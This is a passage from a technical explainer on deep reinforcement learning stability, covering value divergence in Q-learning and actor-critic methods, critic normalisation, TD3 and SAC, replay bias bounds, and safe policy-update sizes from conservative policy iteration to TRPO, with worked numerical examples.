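The researchers also tested prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often and so takes the data further from what the current policy would produce. For plain Q-learning, the rate rose from 52% with uniform sampling to 77% with the strongest prioritisation. For double Q-learning, it rose from 2% to 23%. Importance weights that partly undo the skew lowered the rate by up to ten percentage points.

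With plain Q-learning, the larger networks soft-diverged in 67% of runs and the small ones in 53%. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a larger network has more room to keep states apart and so should behave more like a table. With double Q-learning, network size made little difference.

Settings with impossible value estimates also tended to score worse, but this correlation doesn't show that the estimates caused the low scores. A ten-step target reduces bootstrapping, but it also passes reward information back ten steps at once, which could speed up learning even if the estimates were stable. Larger networks had more soft divergence but better scores. Some plain Q-learning agents had value estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates preserved the ranking of the actions.

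The best-scoring setting was plain Q-learning without a target network, using ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. It lacked both standard protections against runaway values, but it bootstrapped the least and sampled the buffer evenly. Training lasted only 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, so the result is weak evidence of which setting would score best after full training.

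The threshold of 100 also misses many errors, because most realistic returns are far below it. A state worth 10 with an estimate of 69 would count as stable. The study is best read as a description of Q-learning with 2018 settings, in which the largest network had 512 hidden units and the program made one update for every four actions.

### Training many times on the same data

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient steps per new environment step. It was 1/4 in the 2018 study. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy algorithms keep it at or below 1, while recent ones go up to about 20. High ratios let an algorithm learn more from scarce data, but they bring back severe divergence.

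Most of this work uses off-policy hybrids such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), in which a policy network supplies the next action instead of a maximum over Q-values. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random transitions on a simulated task of spinning an object with a finger, trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates without new data, and then resumed normal training. An earlier study had found that agents never recover from this treatment, and had blamed overfitting to early experience.

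Hussing and colleagues found that the critic's estimates started at a sensible level and then exploded, even on the transitions it was trained on. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on its training data. The agents could still learn afterwards, but only after a long time, and the delay grew with the number of updates they had gone through.

Divergence probably begins when the policy proposes an action in the next state that the buffer doesn't contain, and the critic overestimates its value. The overestimate enters the target, and because no data cover that action, nothing corrects it. Each further update then raises the estimates for the recorded actions towards it. Hussing and colleagues suspect that Adam, the usual optimiser, speeds up this spread because it scales its steps by running averages of past gradients. Forcing the policy to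 stay close to the recorded actions greatly reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it, which supports the explanation based on unrecorded actions better than the part about Adam.

The same thing happens in ordinary training. In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, with 32 updates per step, the values diverged at unpredictable times, not only at the beginning.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report more recent rates in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They trained deliberately fragile agents, mostly SAC, whose critics had layers 2,048 units wide and no normalisation. They stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average absolute value estimate exceeded 10⁶. At four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant crossed one of these limits within 80,000 steps. None of the 40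 runs on three other bodies did. The runs on each task differed only in their random seeds.

The count of 31 of 64 would probably be higher with longer training, since values were still rising at the end of 30 of the other 33 Walker2d runs. But standard networks with two layers of 256 units kept their values under control on the same task, even at 16 updates per step. The rates therefore apply to critics widened without the usual safeguards.

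Bu and colleagues found that how fast the value estimates rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000 ranked the Ant runs almost perfectly by how soon they would hit the limit, and the Walker2d runs moderately well. This warning came long before the failure, since the values in a typical failing Walker2d run still had to grow 122-fold. Despite the paper's title, the experiments can't show that growing values never recover, because those runs were stopped at the limit. In the 2018 Atari study, estimates did recover from more than a million, though with much smaller networks and far fewer updates per step.

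### Normalisation and bounded values

A critic's output is the dot product of its last hidden layer's features and a final set of weights, and an unfamiliar action can produce enormous features. Hussing and colleagues divide the features by their length before this last step. Suppose the features are (3, 4) and the final weights are (10, 5). The output without normalisation is 50. The features have length 5, so normalising them gives (0.6, 0.8) and an output of 10. If an unfamiliar action produced features of (300, 400), the output would be 5,000 without normalisation and still 10 with it. With these weights, the normalised output cannot exceed the length of the weight vector, about 11.2, for any input. The weights can still grow, but only slowly, and their growth affects all inputs together.

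In the test with 1,000 transitions, this one-line change stopped the divergence entirely, and the agent began to learn as soon as new data arrived. Weight decay and dropout, which are general-purpose ways to restrain a network, had helped only partly. On 15 standard control tasks, normalised critics at 8 updates per step matched the average score of ordinary critics at 32, even though the ordinary agents were periodically reset, meaning that their networks were reinitialised and retrained from the buffer. On a set of simulated dog tasks, SAC with resets did no better than random actions. With normalisation, it learned well at one update per step, which suggests that divergence can be the main obstacle even without heavy reuse of data.

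Layer normalisation is a related technique that rescales the activations inside the network separately for each input. *R2R2* says that the architectures BRO and SimBa, which rely on it and similar regularisation, rival the data efficiency of methods that learn a model of the environment. On Walker2d at four updates per step, Bu and colleagues found that layer normalisation cut the number of runs hitting their limit from 17 of 32 to none. The median return also fell, so the stable critics did not produce better policies on that task.

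Batch normalisation rescales activations by the statistics of the whole batch. This is a problem for off-policy critics, because they train on actions from the replay buffer but policy updates evaluate them on the policy's current actions, whose statistics may be quite different. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using the current batch's statistics in policy updates badly hurt performance. Averages stored during training gave stable learning and beat the unnormalised baseline, but did poorly on one task with a small buffer.

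Another approach normalises the values themselves. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales the critic's values by their spread in each batch, without changing the solution TD learning is heading for. In training from a fixed dataset, this stopped the value scale from growing, whereas normalising only the policy's side of the update had slowed the growth but not stopped it.

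Classification losses go further by fixing the range in advance. The critic outputs probabilities for a set of bins, say at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and its value estimate is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. For a target of 37, the critic learns to put a probability of 0.3 on the bin at 30 and 0.7 on the bin at 40. Under a squared-error loss, a target that is wrong by 1,000 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as one that is wrong by 10. Under the classification loss, the gradient on each bin's logit is a difference between two probabilities, so its size can't exceed 1. The estimate also can't leave the range from 0 to 100, though it can still be badly wrong inside it, and the designer has to choose a range wide enough for the true values.

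FastTD3 and FastSAC, two recent methods that gather data from many simulated robots at once, use fixed bins of this kind. *FastDSAC* (Lu, Dun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bins with a bell curve whose width the critic learns. It also limits how far the next action in the target can be from the policy's average action, which keeps rare, extreme actions out of the targets. An offset x becomes c × tanh(x), so with c = 0.5, an offset of 2 shrinks to 0.48. On four locomotion tasks, FastDSAC reached the highest final returns. FastSAC's returns rose quickly but lost some of their gains later in training, even though its values were bounded. The comparison used only three random seeds.

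### How much of the trouble is the triad?

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) separated the possible causes on eight problems small enough to solve exactly. They gave the program perfect targets, perfect coverage of the states or both, and checked which errors remained. Only 0.9% of their experiments with neural networks diverged, meaning that the largest estimate exceeded ten times the correct one. This rate isn't comparable with the Atari rates because the problems were much smaller and the method held its targets fixed while the network fitted them, which amounts to using a target network.

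Small networks were a bigger problem than divergence. Even with every state covered and no sampling error, they often settled far from the best solution they could represent, while larger networks came much closer. To reach the right values by bootstrapping, a network must also represent the intermediate values, and small networks often couldn't. Fast-moving targets did little harm except with the two smallest networks.

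Fu and colleagues also found that overfitting was a problem. Too few gradient steps per sample made learning slow, while too many made it fast at first and worse later. Hussing and colleagues instead attribute some of the damage from many steps per sample to a failure to fit the data at all. Both explanations can be right, because Fu and colleagues studied much smaller problems with mostly stable values.

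The evidence on off-policy data is mixed. In Fu and colleagues' experiments without sampling error, data spread widely over states and actions worked best, and replayed data did better than the current policy's own data. But when they added sampling error and used networks with 16 units per layer, reweighting the buffer to match the current policy raised the average return from 0.18 to 0.45 of an expert's. With 64 units, reweighting raised it from 0.23 to 0.39, less than the 0.49 that prioritised replay achieved. On-policy data seem to matter most when the network is too small to fit everything, which is also where the linear theory applies most directly.

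Exploration is a separate difficulty. With normalised critics, Hussing and colleagues still saw performance fall slightly between 8 and 32 updates per step. Resetting only the policy network recovered much of the loss, even though the critic's values were no longer diverging. On a hopping task, the standard correction for overestimation, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, made the agent too pessimistic to find the better behaviour. With a single normalised critic, the agent outperformed one with full resets. On some other tasks a single critic was unstable, so normalisation doesn't replace the correction for overestimation.

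## What goes wrong when a policy is trained through an off-policy critic?

When a policy learns through an off-policy critic, training moves it towards the actions with the highest value estimates. These are often the actions that the critic overestimates most, and their estimates then become targets for the critic's next updates. The maximum in Q-learning has a similar effect, but here the policy is a second network that gets better at finding the critic's errors as it trains.

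### The feedback loop in DDPG

Deep Q-learning compares the Q-values of all available actions, so it needs a short list of them. Robot motors take continuous values. Even if each joint of a seven-joint arm had only three settings, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations to compare at every step. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) for such problems. It trains a policy network, μ, that outputs a single action for each state:

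critic's target = r + γ Q_copy(s′, μ_copy(s′))

policy gradient = average of (slope of Q with respect to the action, at μ(s)) × (slope of μ(s) with respect to its parameters)

Each policy update shifts the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The policy and critic networks both train on batches from a replay buffer, and each has a slowly updated copy.

Suppose the action is a single number a between −1 and 1, and its true value is 1 − a², so the best action is 0. The critic's estimate is 1 − a² + 0.5a. Its error, 0.5a, averages zero over all actions, but the policy moves to the action with the highest estimate, a = 0.25. The estimate there is 1.0625 and the true value is 0.9375, so the critic overestimates the chosen action by 0.125, and the policy is worse than before. If every state had this error, bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 would raise the bias to about 12.4.

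Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this happens in general. They compared two small updates from the same policy, one following the critic's slope and one following the true values. The update that follows the critic reaches at least as high an estimate, and the update that follows the true values reaches at least as high a true value. If the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, then:

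estimate for first policy ≥ estimate for second ≥ true value of second ≥ true value of first

The critic therefore overestimates the policy that it trained. In the example, the four numbers are 1.0625, 1, 1 and 0.9375.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation in DDPG by comparing its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the policy then obtained. They found clear overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d. Lillicrap and colleagues had earlier found that DDPG's estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, though it still learned good policies on the harder tasks. They needed target copies of both the actor and the critic to train the critic consistently without divergence.

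In another experiment on Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with either a fixed policy or one that kept learning from the critic, using copies that moved 1%, 10% or 100% of the way to the current network at each update. With the fixed policy, all three settings converged to similar values, although the 100% setting was more volatile. With the learning policy, the fast-moving copies led to highly divergent values. A fixed policy can neither exploit the critic's errors nor drift away from the data, so the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

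### Twin critics, delayed updates and smoothed targets

Double DQN's fix for overestimation works poorly here. It would use the current policy to choose the next action and the critic's copy to estimate that action's value. Because the policy changes slowly, the current networks and their copies are too similar to correct each other's errors, and Fujimoto and colleagues measured about as much overestimation with this fix as in DDPG. They proposed Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), which changes DDPG in three ways.

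TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. This is called clipped double Q-learning, which is unrelated to PPO's clipping. Using the second critic's estimate alone would not be enough. The critics share a replay buffer and affect each other's targets, so the second estimate is sometimes the higher one.

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can cause underestimation instead. If the critics had independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower estimate would be too low by a third on average, and bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 could turn this into a bias of −33. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates less harmful than overestimates because the policy avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't spread the error. The minimum also favours states with less noisy estimates. However, *WD3* (2020) reports that TD3's underestimation hurts its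 performance.

TD3 also updates the policy and the copies only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its errors before the policy acts on them. Finally, it adds random noise to the next action in the target, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped to ±0.5. If the critic has a false peak of height 10 and width 0.1 centered on the policy's action, the peak adds 10 to the value in the target without noise, but only about 2 on average with it, because about a fifth of the noisy actions land on the peak.

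Fujimoto and colleagues tested each part by adding or removing it, and ran each setting ten times for a million steps. The table gives average returns at the end of training.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG with TD3's network and settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| The same, plus twin critics | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
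| TD3 without twin critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

Twin critics accounted for nearly all the improvement on Ant and much of it on Walker2d. They did not help on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where better settings alone produced most of the gain. On Hopper, no single part achieved much on its own, but removing any one of them from TD3 lowered the score by about 900 points or more. Delayed updates and smoothing made little difference on the other tasks. Overestimation therefore seems to be the main obstacle on some tasks and a minor one on others.

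### The entropy bonus in SAC

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but its policy chooses actions at random from a distribution that it learns. The objective adds a bonus for randomness to every reward:

objective = expected sum of ( r + α × entropy of the policy in that state )

Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The weight α is called the temperature. Each update moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so an action with a slightly higher estimated value becomes somewhat more likely but does not take all the probability.

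Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and the critic's estimate for one of them is off by 1, upward or downward with equal probability. If the policy always takes the action with the higher estimate, the state's estimated value is 11 when the error is upward and 10 when it is downward, so the average error is 0.5. With α = 1, SAC's value for the state, including the entropy bonus, is log(e^Q₁ + e^Q₂). The upward error raises this value by 0.62 and the downward error lowers it by 0.38, so the average error is 0.12. With a very small α, the average error would be close to 0.5 again.

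Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with a variant that had two critics but a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus, much like DDPG. On a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, results were similar across five runs of SAC but varied widely across five runs of the variant. Both had two critics, so the difference comes from SAC's stochastic policy and entropy bonus. SAC could learn the task even with one critic, and the second mainly sped up training.

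The bonus needs tuning, however. If rewards are too small relative to it, the policy stays nearly uniform and learns little. If they are too large, the policy quickly becomes almost deterministic and can settle on poor behaviour. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. SAC also became unstable when the critic's copy was updated too quickly. When Fujimoto and colleagues ran SAC's published code on Ant, they got an average return of 655, compared with 1,005 for DDPG.

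DDPG did not overcome these difficulties. In Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments, it made no progress on Ant or either of two humanoid tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) still describes it as prone to overestimation and sensitive to its settings.

### Combining fresh and replayed data

TD3 and SAC train their policies entirely through the critic. Several methods from 2016 and 2017 combine the critic's gradient with an ordinary policy gradient estimated from fresh data. The ordinary gradient is nearly unbiased but noisier than the critic's gradient, which carries over any error in the critic. These methods differ in what they take from fresh data and what they take from off-policy data.

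| Method | From fresh data | From replay |
|---|---|---|
| ACER (Atari version) | One policy-gradient step | Several further steps with reweighted samples; critic training |
| PGQL | Policy-gradient steps | Q-learning updates to values implied by the policy |
| Q-Prop | The whole policy update | Critic training only |
| Interpolated Policy Gradient | A share 1 − ν of the policy gradient | Critic training and, in some versions, the states for the critic's share ν |

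*Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016) introduces ACER, which weights each replayed action by its importance ratio. Large ratios make the gradient noisy, so ACER caps them at 10 and uses the critic to make up the difference. Suppose the current policy takes an action with probability 0.6 and the old policy took it with probability 0.03, giving a ratio of 20. With the cap, recorded samples supply 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 of the action's probability, and the critic's estimate supplies the other 0.3. If the ratio is below 10, the sample gets its full weight and the critic adds no correction.

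ACER computes the critic's targets from several real rewards, giving later ones less weight if the current policy is unlikely to take the recorded actions. It also limits how far each update can move the policy from a running average of past policies. Wang and colleagues tested ACER on 57 Atari games with 0, 1, 4 or 8 replay steps for each on-policy step. With more replay, ACER learned faster per game frame, with diminishing returns, and it nearly matched the best DQN variant of the time.

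The version of ACER for continuous actions trains entirely on replayed data. In tests on three simulated bodies, removing the multi-step corrections, the limit on policy changes or the special critic architecture clearly reduced performance. The cut-off with its correction made no difference on a fish and a two-legged walker, but the humanoid stood with it and only knelt without it. These results use the best 5 of 30 settings for each method, so they are better evidence of what ACER can achieve than of how reliably it does so.

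PGQL, from O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, relies on a link between policies and Q-values. If policy-gradient training with an entropy bonus has settled in a table-based problem, the advantages follow directly from the policy's probabilities:

A(s, a) = α ( log π(a|s) + entropy of π in s )

With α = 0.1 and action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two actions have advantages of 0.02 and −0.20. Adding the state's value to each advantage gives Q-values, though the formula holds only approximately for neural networks. PGQL then improves these Q-values by Q-learning on replayed data, which also changes the policy because the Q-values are computed from its probabilities. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that PGQL outperformed both Q-learning and A3C, an on-policy actor-critic method, on the full set of Atari games.

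Q-Prop, from Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Prop*, uses replay to train the critic but updates the policy only on fresh data. Its policy gradient has two parts:

gradient = critic's gradient + average of ∇ log π(a|s) × (observed advantage − critic's predicted advantage)

The second part corrects the first. Suppose the action is a number, the true advantage rises by 1.5 for each unit of action, and the critic's slope is 2. The critic's gradient for the policy's average action is 2, the correction averages −0.5, and the sum is the correct 1.5. If the critic's slope were 10, the correction would average −8.5 and the sum would still be 1.5, but the correction would be much noisier than the original policy gradient. A bad critic can therefore slow learning even though it adds no bias, so Q-Prop also has versions that adjust how strongly the critic's prediction counts in each state.

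In *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), Hu, Pi and colleagues later built a hybrid on PPO's objective. It updates the policy only on samples where the policy is no more likely than the old one to take a good action, or no less likely to take a bad one. They argue that, in theory, the two policies can then be arbitrarily far apart. They tested the method on a pendulum task and a quadrotor drone, mostly in simulation. The states in the data still come from the older policy.

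### A bound on the error from replay

Replay can distort the policy gradient in two ways: the critic's values can be wrong, and the replayed states can differ from those that the current policy would visit. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017), in *Interpolated Policy Gradient*, bounded both effects for a whole family of methods. Their method mixes the two gradients with an adjustable share, ν:

gradient = (1 − ν) × policy gradient from fresh data + ν × critic's gradient

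If a share ν of the policy gradient comes from the critic, ν = 0 gives an ordinary policy gradient and ν = 1 gives a method close to DDPG. If the critic's gradient is noise-free, the variance is proportional to (1 − ν)². A share of 0.2 then removes 36% of the variance, while the bias from the critic rises only in proportion to ν. This is a reason to expect small shares to work well.

The bound limits how far the estimated return of an updated policy can be from its true return. The derivation starts with the exact identity that the new policy's return equals the current policy's return plus the discounted sum of the current policy's advantages, averaged over the states and actions of the new policy. Since the new policy hasn't yet acted, the derivation needs three approximations.

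1. The method replaces the new policy's states with the current policy's states. If two policies choose differently with probability at most D at each step, they have parted ways by step t with probability at most tD. Summing this over time with discounting gives an error of at most 2ζD × γ/(1 − γ)², where ζ (zeta) is the new policy's largest average advantage over the current one in any state.
2. For the critic's share, the method replaces true advantages with the critic's. If these are wrong by at most δ, the error over all steps is at most νδ/(1 − γ).
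3. The method takes the states for the critic's share from replay. The argument from the first step applies again, with the older policies' states in place of the current policy's, and with ε (epsilon), the critic's version of ζ.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and D is never larger than its square root. The result is:

error ≤ νδ/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)² × ( νε √KL(current, data) + ζ √KL(new, current) )

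Each KL term here is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. The second is so large because small differences between the policies add up over many steps. For example, two policies that choose different actions 1% of the time can follow different trajectories within 100 steps in 63% of runs.

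Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds 100. The critic's share is 0.2, its advantage estimates are off by up to 0.5, ε and ζ are both 0.1, and both KL divergences are 0.01.

| Term | Grows with | Size in this example |
|---|---|---|
| νδ/(1 − γ) | the critic's error | 10 |
| νε √KL(current, data) × 19,800 | the distance between the current policy and the data's policy | about 40 |
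| ζ √KL(new, current) × 19,800 | the size of the update | 198 |

The total is about 248. Guessing a return of 50 for every policy would never be wrong by more than 50, so the bound gives no useful information about the actual return here. With ζ unchanged, the third term would fall below 1 only if the KL divergence were below about 0.0000003. In their experiments, Gu and colleagues set the limit on each update to 0.01 or 0.1.

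The bound shows which quantities can cause bias and how they combine. For example, the second term is the product of the critic's share, the change in the policy and the distance from the data, so replay adds less to the bound if any of them is small. The bound can't be used to predict whether replay will help on a given task or which share is best. It also doesn't limit the bias a diverging critic can cause, because the theorem puts no limit on δ, the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

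Gu and colleagues also derive an algorithm that never makes the policy worse, whatever the critic or the replayed data. It maximises the estimated return minus a penalty based on the bound. They note that the algorithm is often impractical, and that each step may change the policy very little when the data come from policies far from the current one.

### What the experiments found

Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on four simulated bodies and averaged three random seeds per setting. Every version with a critic trained it on replayed data. They varied the critic's share and the states at which they computed its gradient. In each table cell, the first number is for states from the fresh batch and the second is for states from the replay buffer. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, doesn't use a Q-function.

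| Critic's share | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TRPO) | 2,889 | 1,520 | 1,487 | 615 |
| 0, with correction (Q-Prop) | 4,178 → 4,182 | 3,374 → 3,479 | 2,832 → 1,692 | 1,423 → 1,519 |
| 0.2 | 3,356 → 3,458 | 4,237 → 4,415 | 3,047 → 1,932 | 1,231 → 920 |
| 0.2, with correction | 4,216 → 4,023 | 3,943 → 3,421 | 1,896 → 1,411 | 1,651 → 1,613 |
| 1 | 2,962 → 4,767 | 3,469 → 3,780 | 2,704 → 805 | 1,571 → 1,530 |

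A share of 0.2 gave the highest score on Ant, Walker and Humanoid, but with a different version on each. On HalfCheetah, the fully critic-driven version with replayed states scored highest. Gu and colleagues also tried shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and found 0.2 the most consistent. They cite a similar result for PGQL, where the equivalent share was 0.1.

Replayed states raised the score of the fully critic-driven version from 2,962 to 4,767 on HalfCheetah. On Walker, they lowered the score of every version, and the fully critic-driven one fell from 2,704 to 805. With three seeds, most of the differences on the other bodies are small enough to be chance. Even the large differences need more runs to confirm, since Bu and colleagues' walking agents diverged or stayed stable depending on the seed alone.

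Plain DDPG got stuck at an average reward of about 1,000 on Ant, in line with the results of Fujimoto et al. and Haarnoja et al. The fully critic-driven version also trained its policy only through an off-policy critic, but it improved steadily to more than three times that reward. Unlike DDPG, it limited each policy update, updated the policy every 5,000 steps instead of every step, and explored with the policy's own randomness.

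To test the effect of exploration, Gu and colleagues gave this version DDPG's exploration noise, which is correlated over time, so a random push in one direction tends to continue for several steps. Performance dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to correlated noise taking the data arbitrarily far from what the learned policy would produce, whereas replay from a series of policies with limited updates stays closer. Lillicrap and colleagues had chosen this noise because it explores efficiently in physical systems with inertia, but Fujimoto and colleagues found no benefit over uncorrelated noise.

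These results are consistent with the bound, in which the possible bias grows with the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Replaying data from closely spaced policies can therefore help, but it doesn't always. The buffer held a million transitions and the policy changed every 5,000, so the oldest data could be 200 updates old. Many small updates can add up to a large distance. Replay did far more damage on Walker than on HalfCheetah, even though Walker had a tighter limit on each update (0.01 versus 0.1).

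The distance between the old and current policies isn't the only factor. In a test on HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues used Q-Prop's correction but computed the critic's gradient on 30,000 replayed states. Learning was faster than with Q-Prop when they drew the states at random from the whole buffer, and worse when they used the most recent ones, even though those came from policies closer to the current one. They suggest that the random sample gave more stable gradients because its states were less correlated. DQN originally used replay to reduce such correlation.

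## Why can one policy update ruin training?

A policy-gradient method can fail even with an accurate critic, no Q-function and no replay buffer, because one oversized update can produce a policy that collects poor data for the next update. Gu and colleagues derived a bound for off-policy hybrids that includes a term for the size of the policy update, and this term remains even when the critic's share is zero.

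### The same step can be small or large

A policy-gradient method sets a step size for the parameters, but the risk of ruining training depends on how much the action probabilities change. When its battery is high, the can-collecting robot searches with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Raising θ from 0 to 2 increases this probability from 50% to 88%, but raising θ from 6 to 8 increases it only from 99.75% to 99.97%.

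With continuous actions, an update of the same size can barely change a policy or replace most of its behaviour, depending on the policy's standard deviation. Suppose a policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution and an update moves the mean by 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the old and new distributions overlap by 96%, and their KL divergence is 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.05, they overlap by only 32%, and the KL divergence is 2. In a neural network, changing one parameter also affects the commands in many states.

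*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) reports this problem with REINFORCE on a simulated walker. Even at a small learning rate, some steps greatly changed the policy's distribution. The final policies tended to jump forward and fall over, which earns reward quickly but ends the run. Methods that limited the change in the distribution did much better on most tasks.

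In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) measured how the return changes as a policy moves along the gradient. They estimated each gradient from a million steps of experience, far more than a normal update uses, so noise is unlikely to explain the results. On many tasks the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method that doesn't limit its updates, often stepped off these cliffs, while PPO mostly avoided them. The number of cliffs depends on the scale of the plot and the rule for counting them, so their exact frequency means little.

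### Why a bad step is hard to undo

In supervised learning, a bad step leaves the training data intact, but the robot collects its data with the policy being updated. If an oversized update sends θ to −10, the robot searches about once in 22,000 high-battery decisions, and a batch of 1,000 such decisions has a 96% chance of containing no search. Because the policy almost always waits, the advantage of waiting is close to zero, and the batch gives almost no gradient. Even the exact gradient is about 5,000 times smaller than at θ = 0.

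A policy can also gradually stop collecting the data it needs. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem with two states in which the policy initially spends 20% of its time in the second. As it learns to stay in the first state, it visits the second less often and learns less there. The share of time in the second state falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a very long time. This happens even with infinitely small steps, so limiting the size of updates can't prevent it. Kakade and Langford's remedy is to restart runs from a wide range of states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

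### Predicting a new policy's return from old data

To choose a safe step, a program needs to know how good the new policy will be before using it. The identity behind Gu and colleagues' bound, which Kakade and Langford proved, gives the exact answer. It is called the performance difference identity:

return(new) = return(old) + E_new( A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + γ² A(s₂, a₂) + … )

Here A is the old policy's advantage, and E_new is the average over runs of the new policy. The proof replaces each advantage with the average TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The first step contributes +γV(s₁) and the second −γV(s₁), so these cancel, as do all later pairs. This leaves the new policy's discounted rewards minus V(s₀), the old policy's value at the start.

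When the robot's battery is high, the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its return from that state is 2. A new policy that always searches makes 1.6 discounted visits to the high state, each with an advantage of 0.75. The identity gives the new policy a return of 2 + 1.6 × 0.75 = 3.2, which is correct.

The trouble is that the 1.6 visits come from running the new policy. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's visits instead, the same substitution as in Gu and colleagues' bound:

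surrogate(new) = return(old) + sum over states of (old policy's discounted visits × new policy's average advantage)

A program can estimate the second part, up to a constant factor, by averaging r × A over the batch, where r is now the probability ratio. As in off-policy TD learning, the ratio doesn't correct for which states the new policy will visit.

The coin-flipping robot makes 1.78 discounted visits to the high state, so the surrogate for always searching is 2 + 1.78 × 0.75 = 3.33, slightly higher than the true return. For a new policy that searches 60% of the time, the surrogate is 2.267 and the true return is 2.261. This step is a fifth as large, and the error is 23 times smaller. In general, the surrogate matches the true return in value and slope at the old policy, and its error grows roughly with the square of the step. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore also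 raises the return, but the slope alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

The error can be much worse than in the robot's task. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road, which earns 1 point, or a bridge, which it can cross slowly for 3 points or fast for an average of −7. The old policy takes the bridge 10% of the time and crosses it fast on 10% of those trips, so the bridge is worth 2 points and the average return is 1.1. One network controls both decisions, and an update raises the chance of taking the bridge to 90% and the chance of crossing it fast to 40%. The table shows the results, without discounting, of applying only part of this update.

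| Share of the update | Takes the bridge | Crosses fast | Predicted change in return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 13% | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| 20% | 26% | 16% | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | +0.25 | −0.35 |
| 100% | 90% | 40% | +0.50 | −1.90 |

The surrogate weights the penalty for fast crossings as if the robot still used the bridge one time in ten. Either change alone would have the predicted effect, but the two together cause the error. The next update will probably steer the robot back to the road, because the average return from using the bridge is now −1, even though crossing it slowly is the best plan.

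### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford used the identity to work out a safe step size. In their method, conservative policy iteration, the program first finds a policy that usually picks actions with high advantages. It then mixes a little of that policy into the old one:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × high-advantage policy

For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the possible loss from the change in visited states is proportional to α², so the gain exceeds the possible loss if α is small enough. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the high-advantage policy has an average advantage of M over the states the old policy visits, then α = (1 − γ)M / (4R) guarantees an improvement of at least M² / (8R). Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so returns also lie between 0 and R.

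With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and M = 0.1, α is 0.00025. The new policy therefore follows the high-advantage policy in only 1 of every 4,000 decisions, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also needs a mixture of policies that keeps growing, which is awkward when each policy is a neural network.

### The TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies that choose actions at random, without mixtures:

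return(new) ≥ surrogate(new) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state)

C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage of any action in any state. The KL divergence is from the old policy to the new one.

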